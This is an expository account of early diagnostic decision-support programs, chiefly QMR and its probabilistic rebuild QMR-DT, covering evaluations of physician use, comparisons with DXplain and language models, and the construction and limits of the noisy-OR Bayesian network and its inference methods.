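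QMR's critique function helped with this. The invented patient in the INTERNIST-1 scoring example had jaundice, spider angiomata and Mallory bodies but no fever. If a physician proposed alcoholic hepatitis, QMR could list the three findings as explained and the fever as expected but absent. This explains the result better than a score of 9 does. But the critique still depended on the old profiles, so it could repeat INTERNIST-1's mistake of treating low potassium as explained by hepatic encephalopathy.

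### The same patient, entered by different people

Before QMR could rank diagnoses, a user had to translate the patient's case into the program's terms. Bankowitz, Blumenfeld and colleagues (1987), in *User Variability in Abstracting and Entering Printed Case Histories*, studied this step by itself by having six physicians who knew QMR well enter the findings from nine published CPCs. Because the text of each case was fixed, any differences between the entries came from the physicians.

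An experiment with 70 internal medicine residents showed how much the user could matter. In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system*, Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003) gave the residents two to four hours of training and two months of access to QMR. Each resident then read four difficult written cases, listed possible diagnoses, used QMR in any way they liked and revised the list. The researchers chose cases in which QMR, used as well as possible, would put the correct diagnosis among its first 20 suggestions. They also saved the last screen each resident looked at, which gave them 272 usable records.

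Residents who were already considering the correct diagnosis were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently. Everyone had the same cases and the same program, so the difference must have come from the findings they entered or the functions they chose. Perhaps residents who suspected a disease picked out the findings that supported it, or residents who were better at diagnosis were also better at seeing which findings mattered.

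In either case, a physician whose first idea appears at the top of QMR's list should not treat the program as an independent second opinion, because the physician's own thinking may have put it there. Two users could also get different lists for the same patient even if the ratings and the arithmetic were both right. An auditor trying to explain a patient's result therefore needs the findings as the user typed them, as well as the profiles and the scoring rules.

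Learning to use QMR took time too. When the team demonstrated it at annual meetings of the American College of Physicians, physicians expected functions that it lacked and had not imagined some of those it offered. An hour's lecture did not correct these misunderstandings. The team gave free copies to physicians who signed up for a tutorial of three half-days, and concluded that people became regular users only if they typed in their own problems with an experienced user beside them.

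### Four programs and 105 cases

By the early 1990s QMR had commercial competitors. For a comparison published in 1994, ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they thought reasonable for each. The evaluators then entered the cases into QMR and three other programs, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, using each program's own vocabulary.

Each program listed the correct diagnosis in between 52% and 71% of cases. On average, only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions were relevant, and each program missed more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists. But each also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but accepted as relevant when they saw them. No program was best on every measure.

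These results support Miller and Masarie's view of what such programs are good for. The two extra ideas per case are valuable because even experts had missed them, but to find them a physician had to read a list on which roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the entries were irrelevant. The evaluators recommended the programs only for physicians who could tell the relevant entries from the irrelevant ones.

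A missed diagnosis can have several causes, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish them. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, compared seven scores for each program on 105 cases. One score recorded whether the disease was in the program's knowledge base, and another whether it appeared anywhere on the program's list. If the disease has no profile, someone needs to write one. If it has a profile but the program leaves it off the list, the fault may be in the ratings, the scoring or the way someone entered the case.

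### Diagnoses gained and lost

These comparisons tested programs alone, whereas Miller and Masarie's argument was about a physician and a program working together. The largest test of that combination used QMR and ILIAD, a program that estimated the probability of each disease it suggested. Friedman, Elstein, Wolf and colleagues (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, recruited 216 faculty members, senior residents and fourth-year medical students, in equal numbers, at three American universities that had not helped develop either program.

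Each participant learned to use one of the programs and worked through 9 of 36 difficult cases, all of them adapted from real patients. For each case they wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses, consulted the program and wrote another list. The researchers lost one person's data, which left 1,935 pairs of lists:

| | Correct diagnosis on the list after consulting | Not on the list after consulting |
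|---|---|---|
| **On the list before consulting** | 647 | 117 |
| **Not on the list before consulting** | 232 | 939 |

The correct diagnosis was on the list 39.5% of the time before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards, a net gain of about six percentage points. Participants added the correct diagnosis 20% of the time when they had missed it and dropped it 15% of the time when they already had it, so they lost one correct diagnosis for every two they gained.

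Everyone followed the same order, and the study had no group that looked at the cases again without a program. Some of the lists may therefore have improved or worsened because people reconsidered a hard case, not because they used a program.

Students gained more than residents and faculty members, and they probably had the most room to improve. *You think the diagnosis is correct but are you right about being right*, in Today's Hospitalist, reported on a follow-up in which faculty members were right in 50% of cases and residents in 44%. The three groups together were right in about 40%. If the groups were of equal size, the students were right in only about a quarter of cases.

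QMR improved the quality of participants' lists by 0.45 standard deviations and ILIAD by 0.20, although ILIAD covered more diseases (920 to QMR's 623) and reported probabilities where QMR had only rough scales. A program can therefore influence physicians without reporting probabilities. But the two programs differed in so many ways that the result is weak evidence about whether probabilities help or hinder physicians.

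### Did physicians reject wrong suggestions?

The 117 lost diagnoses could mean that bad advice from the programs misled people, but Berner and colleagues pointed out that participants may instead have overlooked or misunderstood good information that the program displayed. This was why they saved the residents' screens. They found that changes in a resident's diagnoses depended on whether the correct one was among the first ten that QMR displayed, and that residents held strongly to their initial diagnoses.

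An earlier experiment with 108 practising physicians had similar results. Berner, Maisiak, Cobbs and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, used three sets of eight written cases, which differed in difficulty and in how much useful information QMR could provide. Physicians did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR provided better information. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, and could use a good suggestion even when it appeared among irrelevant ones.

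That last result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that physicians could reject bad suggestions. In the experiment with residents, each list could hold up to 20 diagnoses, and a resident's answer counted as correct if the right disease was anywhere on it. Someone could add the right disease along with several wrong ones and get full credit. A smaller experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital had an even narrower design. Twenty first-year residents saw another program's suggestions for three cases, and many changed their leading diagnosis. The program listed the correct disease first in all three cases, so a resident who always accepted its top suggestion would have been right every time.

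To measure directly how often physicians reject bad advice, researchers would have to give some of them misleading lists and count how often they resisted them. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that physicians often adopted correct suggestions from QMR, and that some abandoned correct diagnoses after using QMR or ILIAD. It remains unclear how well they recognised errors in the programs' advice.

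The residents' attachment to their first ideas also raises the question of when a program should offer suggestions. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients. Some saw a list of possible diagnoses before they gathered further information. Others gave their own diagnosis first and then saw the alternatives they could not yet rule out. A third group had no help. Compared with no help, early suggestions raised accuracy by 6 percentage points (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). Late suggestions had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.10, 0.88 to 1.37). The two intervals overlap substantially, so this is only modest evidence that early help is better than late.

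Physicians may diagnose more accurately if they see the program's list before forming an opinion, but they then have no independent opinion to compare with it. Those who form an opinion first can make that comparison, but they tend to stick to their original view.

### Keeping the profiles up to date

The physicians in these experiments had to trust that the profiles were current. Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1% to 3% a year, mostly because of new laboratory and imaging tests. With 623 profiles averaging 85 findings each, about 530 to 1,600 entries would change each year.

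If a new profile for a widespread fungal infection lacked the urinary and genital findings listed for disseminated tuberculosis, someone on Myers's team went back to the library to check whether the gap was real. The team also kept its test cases, about 2,000 over two decades, and reran the textbook ones every two or three years to check that later changes had not harmed the results. The reruns protected against new mistakes but were less useful for finding outdated ratings, since the system could diagnose a textbook case correctly even with several ratings slightly wrong.

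Someone had to read the literature again for that. The team aimed to review each disease from scratch every five to ten years, or sooner if important new evidence appeared. Myers did this for Legionnaires' disease in 1980. The original profile was written soon after the disease was discovered, when only isolated case reports existed, and by 1980 hospitals had published larger series of patients. If each review took two to four weeks, as a new profile did, keeping to this schedule for all 623 diseases would have occupied two to ten people full time.

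The seven-site experiment on perinephric abscess had shown that experts could write similar new profiles from the same articles. Dario Giuse, Nunzia Giuse and Miller then studied how existing profiles change when they are updated. In *Evaluation of Long-Term Maintenance of a Large Medical Knowledge Base* (1995), five physicians who had not helped to build the knowledge base independently updated 15 QMR profiles. Most often they changed a frequency rating or added a finding. Laboratory findings needed changes much more often than symptoms or physical examination signs. The physicians made changes mainly because of new evidence, although they cited articles from as far back as 1944. Giuse and colleagues concluded that the work was demanding and could profoundly alter parts of the knowledge base.

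A profile's age therefore matters to an auditor, and its laboratory entries are the ones to check first. The editing program from the seven-site experiment made such checks easier. It recorded how strongly each source supported an entry, on a scale of 1 to 5, and averaged the published counts to suggest a frequency. If 15 of 31 patients (48%) had a finding, the natural rating was a 3. A later reader could redo that calculation, which was impossible for older ratings with no record of their sources.

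By 2010 the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years of work. Miller writes that research agencies, which pay for new ideas, no longer regarded further work on a mature system as research, so QMR needed another source of money. Masarie left the university in 1990 to found a company that sold QMR, and a year or two later First DataBank, part of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company. Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 QMR was no longer on the market. Miller suspects that First DataBank's customers never got enough training to become long-term users. His suspicion fits what the team had seen at the physicians' meetings.

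### DXplain and the language models

Massachusetts General Hospital still develops DXplain, one of QMR's rivals in the 1994 comparison. Development began in 1984, and the system now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model for Clinical Diagnoses* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ChatGPT and Gemini, general-purpose language models that learned from enormous amounts of text and have no disease profiles for a physician to look up. The test used 36 difficult, unpublished cases from real patients, and a system succeeded if the correct diagnosis was among the first 25 it listed.

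| | With laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% | 56% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini | 58% | 39% |

Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that includes DXplain's developers, announced the study under the title *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*. The title is stronger than the evidence, because the differences were not statistically significant and, with laboratory results, DXplain led ChatGPT by three cases. The team used DXplain between January and May 2024, so the language models were probably from that period too, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

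The systems also failed on different patients. Of nine cases that DXplain missed, the language models listed the correct diagnosis in six. The researchers suggested combining them, with a language model picking the findings out of a physician's notes and DXplain using those findings to rank diseases. The physician would then not have to translate the case into fixed terms. Someone would still need to check the translation, because an error by the language model would affect DXplain's ranking just as a physician's error would.

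Arya Rao and colleagues tested language models on successive stages of a case. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the information, but Mass General Brigham reported in 2026 that every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis. Scoring only the final diagnosis would have missed this weakness, which matters to a physician who wants to use the differential as QMR's users did, to see what else the patient might have.

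Other systems do much better when they can gather information for themselves. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Its AI system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which also supplied INTERNIST-1's test cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

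A gap that wide weakens the physician's own opinion as a check. On the very hard cases, MAI-DxO must have been right and a physician wrong at least 47% of the time, and the reverse at most 17% of the time. A physician who overruled it at every disagreement would reject far more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. Miller and Masarie's physician could reject a suggestion from QMR because it did not fit the patient, often with good reason. To catch the 17% of hard cases that MAI-DxO gets wrong, a physician would need to find a fault in the particular diagnosis, such as a finding it fails to explain, and the accuracy figures do not measure how often physicians can do that.

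## QMR-DT: the same knowledge turned into probabilities

While the Pittsburgh team was developing QMR, a group based mainly at Stanford rebuilt the INTERNIST-1 profiles as a Bayesian network called QMR-DT. Someone with enough hospital records could check its probabilities by counting patients, which was impossible with INTERNIST-1's scores. A probability of 9%, for example, implies that about 9 in every 100 patients with the same findings have the disease. Shwe and colleagues wanted probabilities for other reasons. Building the network forced them to make their assumptions explicit, and a hospital could replace the network's disease rates with its own. The group also hoped to use the probabilities later to work out which tests and treatments were worth their cost. This is why the "DT" stands for "decision theoretic", although the 1991 version only made diagnoses.

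The network's 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows all come from a copy of the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base from about 1986, which Miller gave the group. QMR's knowledge base had changed by then, and its June 1989 version covered more than 600 diseases. The two are easy to confuse because Shwe and colleagues call their source "the QMR knowledge base" for simplicity, and Jaakkola and Jordan (1999), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, give the network "approximately 600" diseases. Max Henrion, a member of the group, worked with another version, which had 576 diseases (Henrion, 1991, *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*). Anyone checking an entry in the 1991 network needs the old INTERNIST-1 profiles, not QMR's.

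The network has two layers of nodes, one node per disease in the upper layer and one per finding in the lower. An arrow runs from a disease to a finding wherever the disease's profile lists that finding, which gives the average disease 76 arrows. No arrows connect two diseases or two findings.

The group converted the frequency and import ratings into probabilities but left out the evoking strengths, which were the hardest ratings to check. They were unnecessary because a Bayesian network calculates how strongly jaundice suggests hepatitis from how common each disease is and how often each one causes jaundice.

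### Several possible causes for one finding

QMR-DT uses the noisy-OR rule to combine the possible causes of a finding, which avoids huge probability tables. Suppose disease A has a 50% chance of causing a finding and disease B has a 20% chance. There is also a 1% chance, called the leak probability, that the finding appears for some other reason, such as a false-positive test or a disease that isn't in the network.

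The noisy-OR rule treats these as three independent chances to produce the finding, which is absent only if all three fail. In a patient with both diseases, A fails with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.8 and the leak with probability 0.99. Multiplying these gives 0.396, so the finding is present with probability 0.604. The same arithmetic covers every combination:

| Diseases present | Finding absent | Finding present |
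|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| A only | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.505 |
| B only | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 | 0.208 |
| A and B | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.396 | 0.604 |

In general, if λ is the leak and qᵢ is the chance that disease i causes the finding, then:

$$P(\text{finding present})=1-(1-\lambda)\prod_{i\ \text{present}}(1-q_i)$$

Heckerman (1989), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, traces the assumption of independent causes to the statistician I. J. Good and the name "noisy OR-gate" to Judea Pearl. He credits the leak to Henrion (1987), in *Some Practical Issues in Constructing Belief Networks*. Without a leak, a combination of diseases would have zero probability if the patient had a single finding that none of those diseases could cause, however well they explained the other findings.

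The rule is reasonable when diseases cause a finding in separate ways. Shwe and colleagues give the example of hidden blood in the stool. Diverticulitis can cause it by inflaming small pouches in the bowel wall, cancer of the right colon can cause it by killing tissue, and neither process much affects the other.

The noisy-OR rule is less accurate when two diseases cause a finding through the same intermediate step. Plasma-cell myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and hyperparathyroidism both cause muscle weakness by raising blood calcium, but the network gives each an independent chance of causing it. The rule also cannot represent a disease that prevents a finding. If one disease raises a patient's calcium and another lowers it, adding the second can never reduce the network's probability of high calcium.

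### How one disease explains away another

Suppose that A and B each have a prior probability of 2%, the highest that any disease has in QMR-DT. Among 100,000 patients, the rule then predicts:

| Diseases present | Patients | Patients with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96,040 | 960 |
| A only | 1,960 | 990 |
| B only | 1,960 | 408 |
| A and B | 40 | 24 |

Of the 2,382 patients with the finding, 1,014 have A and 432 have B. For a patient with the finding, the probability of A is therefore 43% and the probability of B is 18%. If a biopsy then proves that the patient has A, the probability of B falls to 2.4%, because only 24 of those 1,014 patients also have B. That is close to the probability of B before the finding was known. If the biopsy rules A out, the probability of B rises to 30%.

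INTERNIST-1 did this more crudely. Once it diagnosed a disease, it permanently set aside every finding in that disease's profile. QMR-DT adjusts by degrees, and new evidence against A automatically raises the probability of B again.

Henrion's general condition for explaining away is that one disease multiplies the chance of a shared finding by less when the other is present. When B is absent, A raises the chance of the finding from 0.01 to 0.505, about fifty-fold. When B is present, A raises it from 0.208 to 0.604, less than threefold. The condition always holds under a noisy-OR, so any two diseases in QMR-DT that share a finding will explain each other away, whether or not that makes medical sense.

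Competition between diseases has a large effect in a network of this size. Heckerman and Shwe (1993), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, ran 20 difficult clinicopathological conference cases through three models that used the same underlying probabilities. In the first case, the patient had four diseases, and QMR-DT gave five diseases a probability above 50%. A second model, which judged each disease separately, with no competition, gave 43 of the top 50 a probability above 50%. Heckerman and Shwe describe QMR's scoring as mathematically equivalent to this second model. The third model assumed that each patient had exactly one disease and gave none of them more than 50%.

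### Where the numbers came from

Nobody estimated the 40,740 link probabilities one by one. For each of the five frequency ratings, Miller gave a range of probabilities, and the group used the midpoint. The group also converted the five import ratings, as a step towards the leaks:

| Rating | Frequency: chance that the disease causes the finding | Import: chance that a significant disease caused the finding |
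|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.92 |

In the alcoholic hepatitis profile, jaundice, spider angiomata and Mallory bodies all have a frequency of 3, so each gets a link probability of 0.50. A finding that occurs in 65% of patients with a disease must be given either 0.50 or 0.80, because no value between them is available. Heckerman and Miller's work gives some support for converting ratings to fixed probabilities this way, since they found that higher frequency ratings corresponded fairly reliably to higher probabilities. But their finding supports only the order of the five values, and the numbers came from one person's judgement.

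The conversion may also count some causes twice. INTERNIST-1's frequency rating describes how often patients with a disease have a finding, whatever the reason. QMR-DT uses it as the chance that the disease itself causes the finding, and then adds the leak. This makes little difference for most findings, but it matters for tachycardia (rapid heartbeat), which has the largest leak in the network, 0.153. About 20% of patients with a disease whose frequency rating for tachycardia is 2 should have a rapid heartbeat. With the leak included, the network predicts 32%, even if they have no other disease.

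INTERNIST-1 had no equivalent of a prior probability, so the group took its priors from national statistics on about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. Those statistics used the standard diagnostic codes of the time, and only about 60% of the INTERNIST-1 disease names closely matched a code. If a disease covered several codes, the group added up their discharges. If a code was broader than the disease, the group used its count as an upper limit. The group then looked for gross outliers and changed some priors based on its own clinical experience. The resulting priors ranged from 0.02 for asthma, angina and diabetes to 0.00002 for ectopic ACTH syndrome, a rare hormonal disorder.

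These rates describe hospital patients and would not suit a clinic. The priors also depend on the patient's age and sex, but the statistics covered age and sex separately, with no figures for, say, women over 55. To combine them, the group assumed that age and sex were independent both among patients in general and among patients with each disease. Shwe and colleagues acknowledge that these two assumptions are inconsistent. For a disease that mainly affects young women and old men, the formula would miss the link between age and sex.

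The **leaks** took the most steps to derive. The group randomly chose 44 findings, about ten at each import level. For each one, Blackford Middleton, a physician in the group, listed the main diseases that could cause it and estimated its false-positive rate. He then judged how likely it was that a significant disease was responsible when the finding occurred. "Significant" meant one of the roughly 750 diseases that the Pittsburgh team had covered or planned to cover. A straight line fitted to his 44 answers gave the import column in the table.

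Suppose the finding shared by A and B has an import of 3, so that a significant disease causes 65% of its occurrences and something else causes 35%. Disease A produces the finding in about 1% of all patients (2% × 0.5) and B in 0.4% (2% × 0.2), a total of 1.4%. The leak is then 1.4% × 35/65, or about 0.75%. It would be 2.2% with an import of 1 and 0.12% with an import of 5. The group calculated the leak this way for all 4,040 findings.

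A physician can follow each step, but the evidence behind the leaks is thin. Import accounted for only 41% of the variation in Middleton's answers (r² = 0.41). The rest may have come from errors in his estimates or from differences between types of finding, such as symptoms and laboratory tests. The group had not yet investigated which. Any error in a prior also carries over into the leaks. The calculation assumes that the network includes all 750 or so significant diseases, but more than 200 were missing, so the leaks are probably too low for findings that those diseases often cause.

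### Assumptions with known exceptions

Shwe and colleagues published medical examples in which their assumptions were false. They planned to start with a simple model and correct whichever assumptions did the most harm.

One assumption is that diseases occur independently of each other. This is reasonable for a heart attack and hyperparathyroidism, but not for aortic stenosis and heart failure, because aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, makes heart failure much more likely. The INTERNIST-1 profiles had links between related diseases, but the group left them out of the network.

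Shwe and Cooper (1991), in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network*, found a case where this mattered. The patient had five diseases, including mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) and secondary pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs that results from another disease). QMR-DT gave mitral stenosis a probability of 80%, but it gave secondary pulmonary hypertension only 0.066% and ranked it 211th. It ranked primary pulmonary hypertension, the form with no underlying cause, first at 99%. Shwe and Cooper blamed the error largely on the missing arrow from mitral stenosis to secondary pulmonary hypertension, which allowed the primary form to explain away the secondary one. A cardiologist might well have caught this by reading the results, since mitral stenosis is itself a reason to doubt that the hypertension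 is primary.

The network also records every disease and finding as either present or absent, which causes problems for laboratory results and for diseases that vary in severity, such as cirrhosis. For example, the level of one liver enzyme is split into three findings: 40 to 119, 120 to 400, and above 400. Because the network treats findings as independent once the patient's diseases are known, it assigns some probability to a single blood sample falling in two of these ranges at once.

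Missing intermediate states, such as high calcium in hyperparathyroidism, lead to double counting, as INTERNIST-1's scoring did.

Another assumption is that diseases cause all their findings, but often the finding causes the disease. The profile for a heart attack lists histories of smoking and diabetes, so the network has arrows from heart attack to both. Heckerman gives alcoholism and cirrhosis as a similar example. The group corrected this only for age and sex, by including them in the priors.

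A reversed arrow can cause explaining away where it should not happen. Suppose the finding shared by diseases A and B in the worked example is smoking. Once a biopsy proves A, the network lowers the probability of B from 18% to 2.4%, as if A had accounted for the smoking. But the patient still smokes, and smoking still raises the risk of B. INTERNIST-1 made the same kind of mistake with low potassium.

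A network lets an auditor see these assumptions in its graph. Someone who knows that aortic stenosis leads to heart failure can look for the arrow and find that it is missing. Checking all the missing arrows is much harder, because 534 diseases form 142,311 pairs and 4,040 findings form more than eight million.

### The test on 23 cases

The group compared QMR-DT with QMR on cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, which experts had written for physicians' continuing education. Of the 62 cases, it dropped 21 because the main diagnosis was missing from one of the knowledge bases, and three because the patient had several diseases. It used 15 of the remaining cases while developing its programs and kept 23 for the test. It entered only what a doctor would typically know after a first evaluation, an average of 18 present findings and 20 absent findings per case.

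The group also tested three variations. One assumed that each patient had exactly one disease. Another gave every disease the same prior, 0.001, and the third gave every finding the same leak, 0.00001. Shwe and colleagues counted how often each version ranked the right diagnosis near the top:

| | QMR | QMR-DT | One disease only | Equal priors | Equal leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
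| In the top 5 | 21 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| In the top 10 | 21 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 16 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 16 |

QMR-DT ranked the right diagnosis first in one more case than QMR did, but QMR ranked it in the top five in three more cases. The difference in ranks was not statistically significant, and Shwe and colleagues concluded that the two programs performed comparably.

But 23 cases are too few to show that the programs were equally good. QMR had the right diagnosis in its top five in three cases where QMR-DT did not (Legionnaires' disease, a platelet disorder and a thyroid cancer), and QMR-DT never did so when QMR did not. If the programs were equally good, three such cases would all favor the same program a quarter of the time. QMR would have needed at least six, with none going the other way, for a conventionally significant result on this measure. That is a lead of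 26 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a smaller but medically important difference.

The test that Shwe and colleagues used compared the ranks, and its result was not far from significant. The statistic was 15, and they would have called the difference significant below 13. QMR placed the right diagnosis higher in six of the ten cases that both programs ranked but ranked differently.

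The group also tested the two programs under different conditions. QMR's designers intended physicians to use it interactively, but the group ran it only once on each case. QMR-DT had to use INTERNIST-1's older vocabulary. QMR had a term for "heart murmur present", so a tester could record that a patient had no murmur. INTERNIST-1 had terms for more than 40 specific kinds of murmur but no general term, so the group marked one common kind as absent and left the rest blank.

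The cases also could not show whether QMR-DT's main advance, allowing for several diseases at once, was useful. Each patient had only one disease, so allowing for more could only add errors. The version that assumed a single disease did slightly better than the full network, though not significantly.

On the same evidence, QMR ranked the thyroid cancer second and QMR-DT ranked it 57th. In the first report of the test, *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System* (1990), Shwe, Middleton and colleagues traced the poor rank to a high level of the thyroid hormone T3. The cancer's profile did not list high T3, so QMR-DT favoured a thyroid inflammation that could cause it. The case's author had meant the patient's oral contraceptives to explain the hormone level, but neither program linked the two. QMR only subtracted points for the unexplained finding, and the other evidence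 for cancer outweighed the penalty. In QMR-DT, the cancer could rank highly only if the leak or a second disease had caused the high T3, and both were improbable.

### Equal priors and equal leaks

Giving every disease the same prior had no significant effect on the ranks, even though the original priors differed by as much as a thousandfold. Shwe and colleagues offered three possible explanations, which the test couldn't distinguish: the hospital priors were too inaccurate to help, the teaching cases had a different mix of diseases from the hospitals, or the findings were strong enough to outweigh the priors.

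Some diseases also changed rank sharply in individual cases, which the totals do not show. With equal priors, coeliac disease rose from 103rd to 4th in one case, and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, fell from 24th to 166th in another. The group compared only ranks, so the test does not show how much the priors affected the probabilities.

Equal leaks made the ranks significantly worse. Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, fell from first place to 352nd in one case, and a spasm of the oesophagus fell from 4th to 445th in another. One reason is that the uniform value, 0.00001, was far below most of the original leaks, which had a median of 0.00019. The leak for tachycardia, a rapid heartbeat, fell by a factor of about 15,000, so the true disease became much less plausible if the patient had tachycardia that it could not cause. Shwe and colleagues noted that a different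 uniform value might have given different results. The experiment shows that very low leaks can make the ranks much worse, but it does not show that the 4,040 individual leaks were accurate.

### Harder cases

The 20 conference cases that Heckerman and Shwe used were a harder test, with up to five diseases in a patient. They judged that QMR-DT agreed with the pathologists' diagnoses better overall than either of the simpler models, although the one-disease model did better in some cases with a single disease. Even so, QMR-DT ranked the correct diagnosis 116th, 212th and 74th in three cases. Heckerman and Shwe point out that the pathologist's diagnosis, though correct, is not always the most probable one given the earlier evidence. Some of the low ranks may therefore have been reasonable, but nobody can tell how many without an independent estimate of the right probabilities.

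Shwe and Cooper noticed another odd result in two difficult cases. QMR-DT gave the highest probabilities to combinations of about ten diseases, but one patient had five diseases and the other had three. They suspected the noisy-OR rule but had not yet established the cause.

### A prior of zero

The national statistics left out some counts by age or sex because the numbers were negligible. The group filled these gaps by subtraction. For primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, the statistics listed 5,000 discharges, 4,000 of them among women, and marked the number of men as negligible, so the group assigned the remaining 1,000 to men.

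In primary aldosteronism, the adrenal glands produce too much of a hormone that raises blood pressure. The statistics listed 3,000 discharges for the disease in total and 3,000 among women. Subtraction left no men, so the network gave men a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so a prior of zero stays zero whatever the symptoms or test results, and QMR-DT could never have diagnosed the disease in a man.

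The group discovered this only when it ran a case outside the 23-case test. The correct diagnosis was primary aldosteronism, and QMR-DT gave it a probability of exactly zero. Of the versions that used the network, only the one with equal priors gave it a nonzero probability, because that version ignored the hospital statistics. Shwe and colleagues then assigned 1,000 discharges to men, halfway between zero and 2,000, the smallest count in the statistics.

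The group had already reviewed its matching of disease names to hospital codes for gross outliers. That review could easily miss this error because the overall prior for the disease was reasonable and the zero appeared only after the calculation for men. A physician reading the published statistics would have seen the word "negligible" instead of a zero. The subtraction rule also looked sensible and had worked for biliary cirrhosis.

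The same rule could produce a zero prior for any other disease whose listed discharges all fell in one sex or age group. Running more cases would reveal such an error only if one of them involved that disease in a patient from a group with a zero prior. A short program could calculate the prior for every disease, age group and sex, and list all the zeros. It would miss a prior that was ten times too low but not zero, which someone could find only by comparing the calculated priors with another source of patient records.

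## Computing a diagnosis in QMR-DT: exact and approximate methods

QMR-DT's stored numbers determine a single probability for each disease in each patient, but a program still has to calculate it. The direct method is to go through every combination of diseases the patient might have. For each one, the program multiplies the priors to get the probability of the combination, then multiplies that by the probability that those diseases would produce the patient's findings. To get the probability of hepatitis, it adds up the results for the combinations that include hepatitis and divides by the total for all combinations.

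QMR-DT's 534 diseases have 2⁵³⁴ possible combinations. Shwe and Cooper estimated that a computer doing 100 billion multiplications a second, over 30 times as many as a leading supercomputer of their day, would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to multiply the priors for all of these combinations, before considering any findings. A computer ten million times faster would still need more than 10¹³⁷ years.

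The 1991 comparison with QMR therefore used estimates of QMR-DT's probabilities. When QMR-DT ranked a thyroid cancer 57th, the model or the estimate could have been at fault. An auditor would have to rule out a bad estimate before blaming the stored numbers.

### Two theorems about the worst case

Gregory Cooper, a member of the QMR-DT group, proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Shwe and Cooper note that this holds even for two-layer networks like QMR-DT. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference within a guaranteed margin of error is also NP-hard.

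A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every instance of it would also provide fast methods for a large family of other problems, in scheduling, routing and logic, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

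But the theorems are about methods that must work on every network and every set of findings, so they don't establish how hard the calculation is for a particular patient. Pathfinder avoids the problem by assuming that each patient has only one disease. MUNIN, a network for nerve disorders, allows several diseases and has over 1,000 nodes. Shwe and colleagues point out that exact methods still work on it because it has only about 2,500 arrows and their arrangement is not too complex.

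QMR-DT is much more densely connected. General-purpose exact methods sort the nodes into overlapping groups and consider every combination of states within each group. Jaakkola and Jordan calculated the size of the largest group for 48 clinicopathological conference cases (CPCs), and the median was about 150 nodes. A group of that size has around 10⁴⁵ combinations.

Jaakkola and Jordan also warn that the two theorems do not prove that exact and approximate inference are equally hard in practice. Engineers often cannot solve the equations for a solid or a fluid exactly, yet their approximations work well. How well approximation works in QMR-DT depends on the patients and the method.

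### Quickscore

Heckerman found an exact method, Quickscore, whose running time depends mainly on the number of findings the patient has, not the number of diseases in the network. It relies on a difference between absent and present findings.

A finding is absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it. Because QMR-DT treats diseases as independent, each disease contributes one factor to the probability of this. If disease i has prior pᵢ and chance qᵢ of causing the finding, and the leak is λ, then:

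$$P(\text{finding absent})=(1-\lambda)\prod_{i}\big[(1-p_i)+p_i(1-q_i)\big]$$

Each bracket covers the two ways a disease can fail to cause the finding: the patient doesn't have it, or has it but it doesn't produce the finding. Multiplying out the brackets would give the sum over all 2⁵³⁴ combinations, so 534 short factors replace that sum. Heckerman credits Judea Pearl with first noticing this.

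In the noisy-OR example, diseases A and B each have a prior of 2%. They cause the shared finding with probabilities of 50% and 20%, and its leak is 1%. The formula gives 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.996, or about 0.976, so the finding is absent in 97,618 of 100,000 patients and present in the other 2,382. The earlier count over all four combinations of A and B gave the same result.

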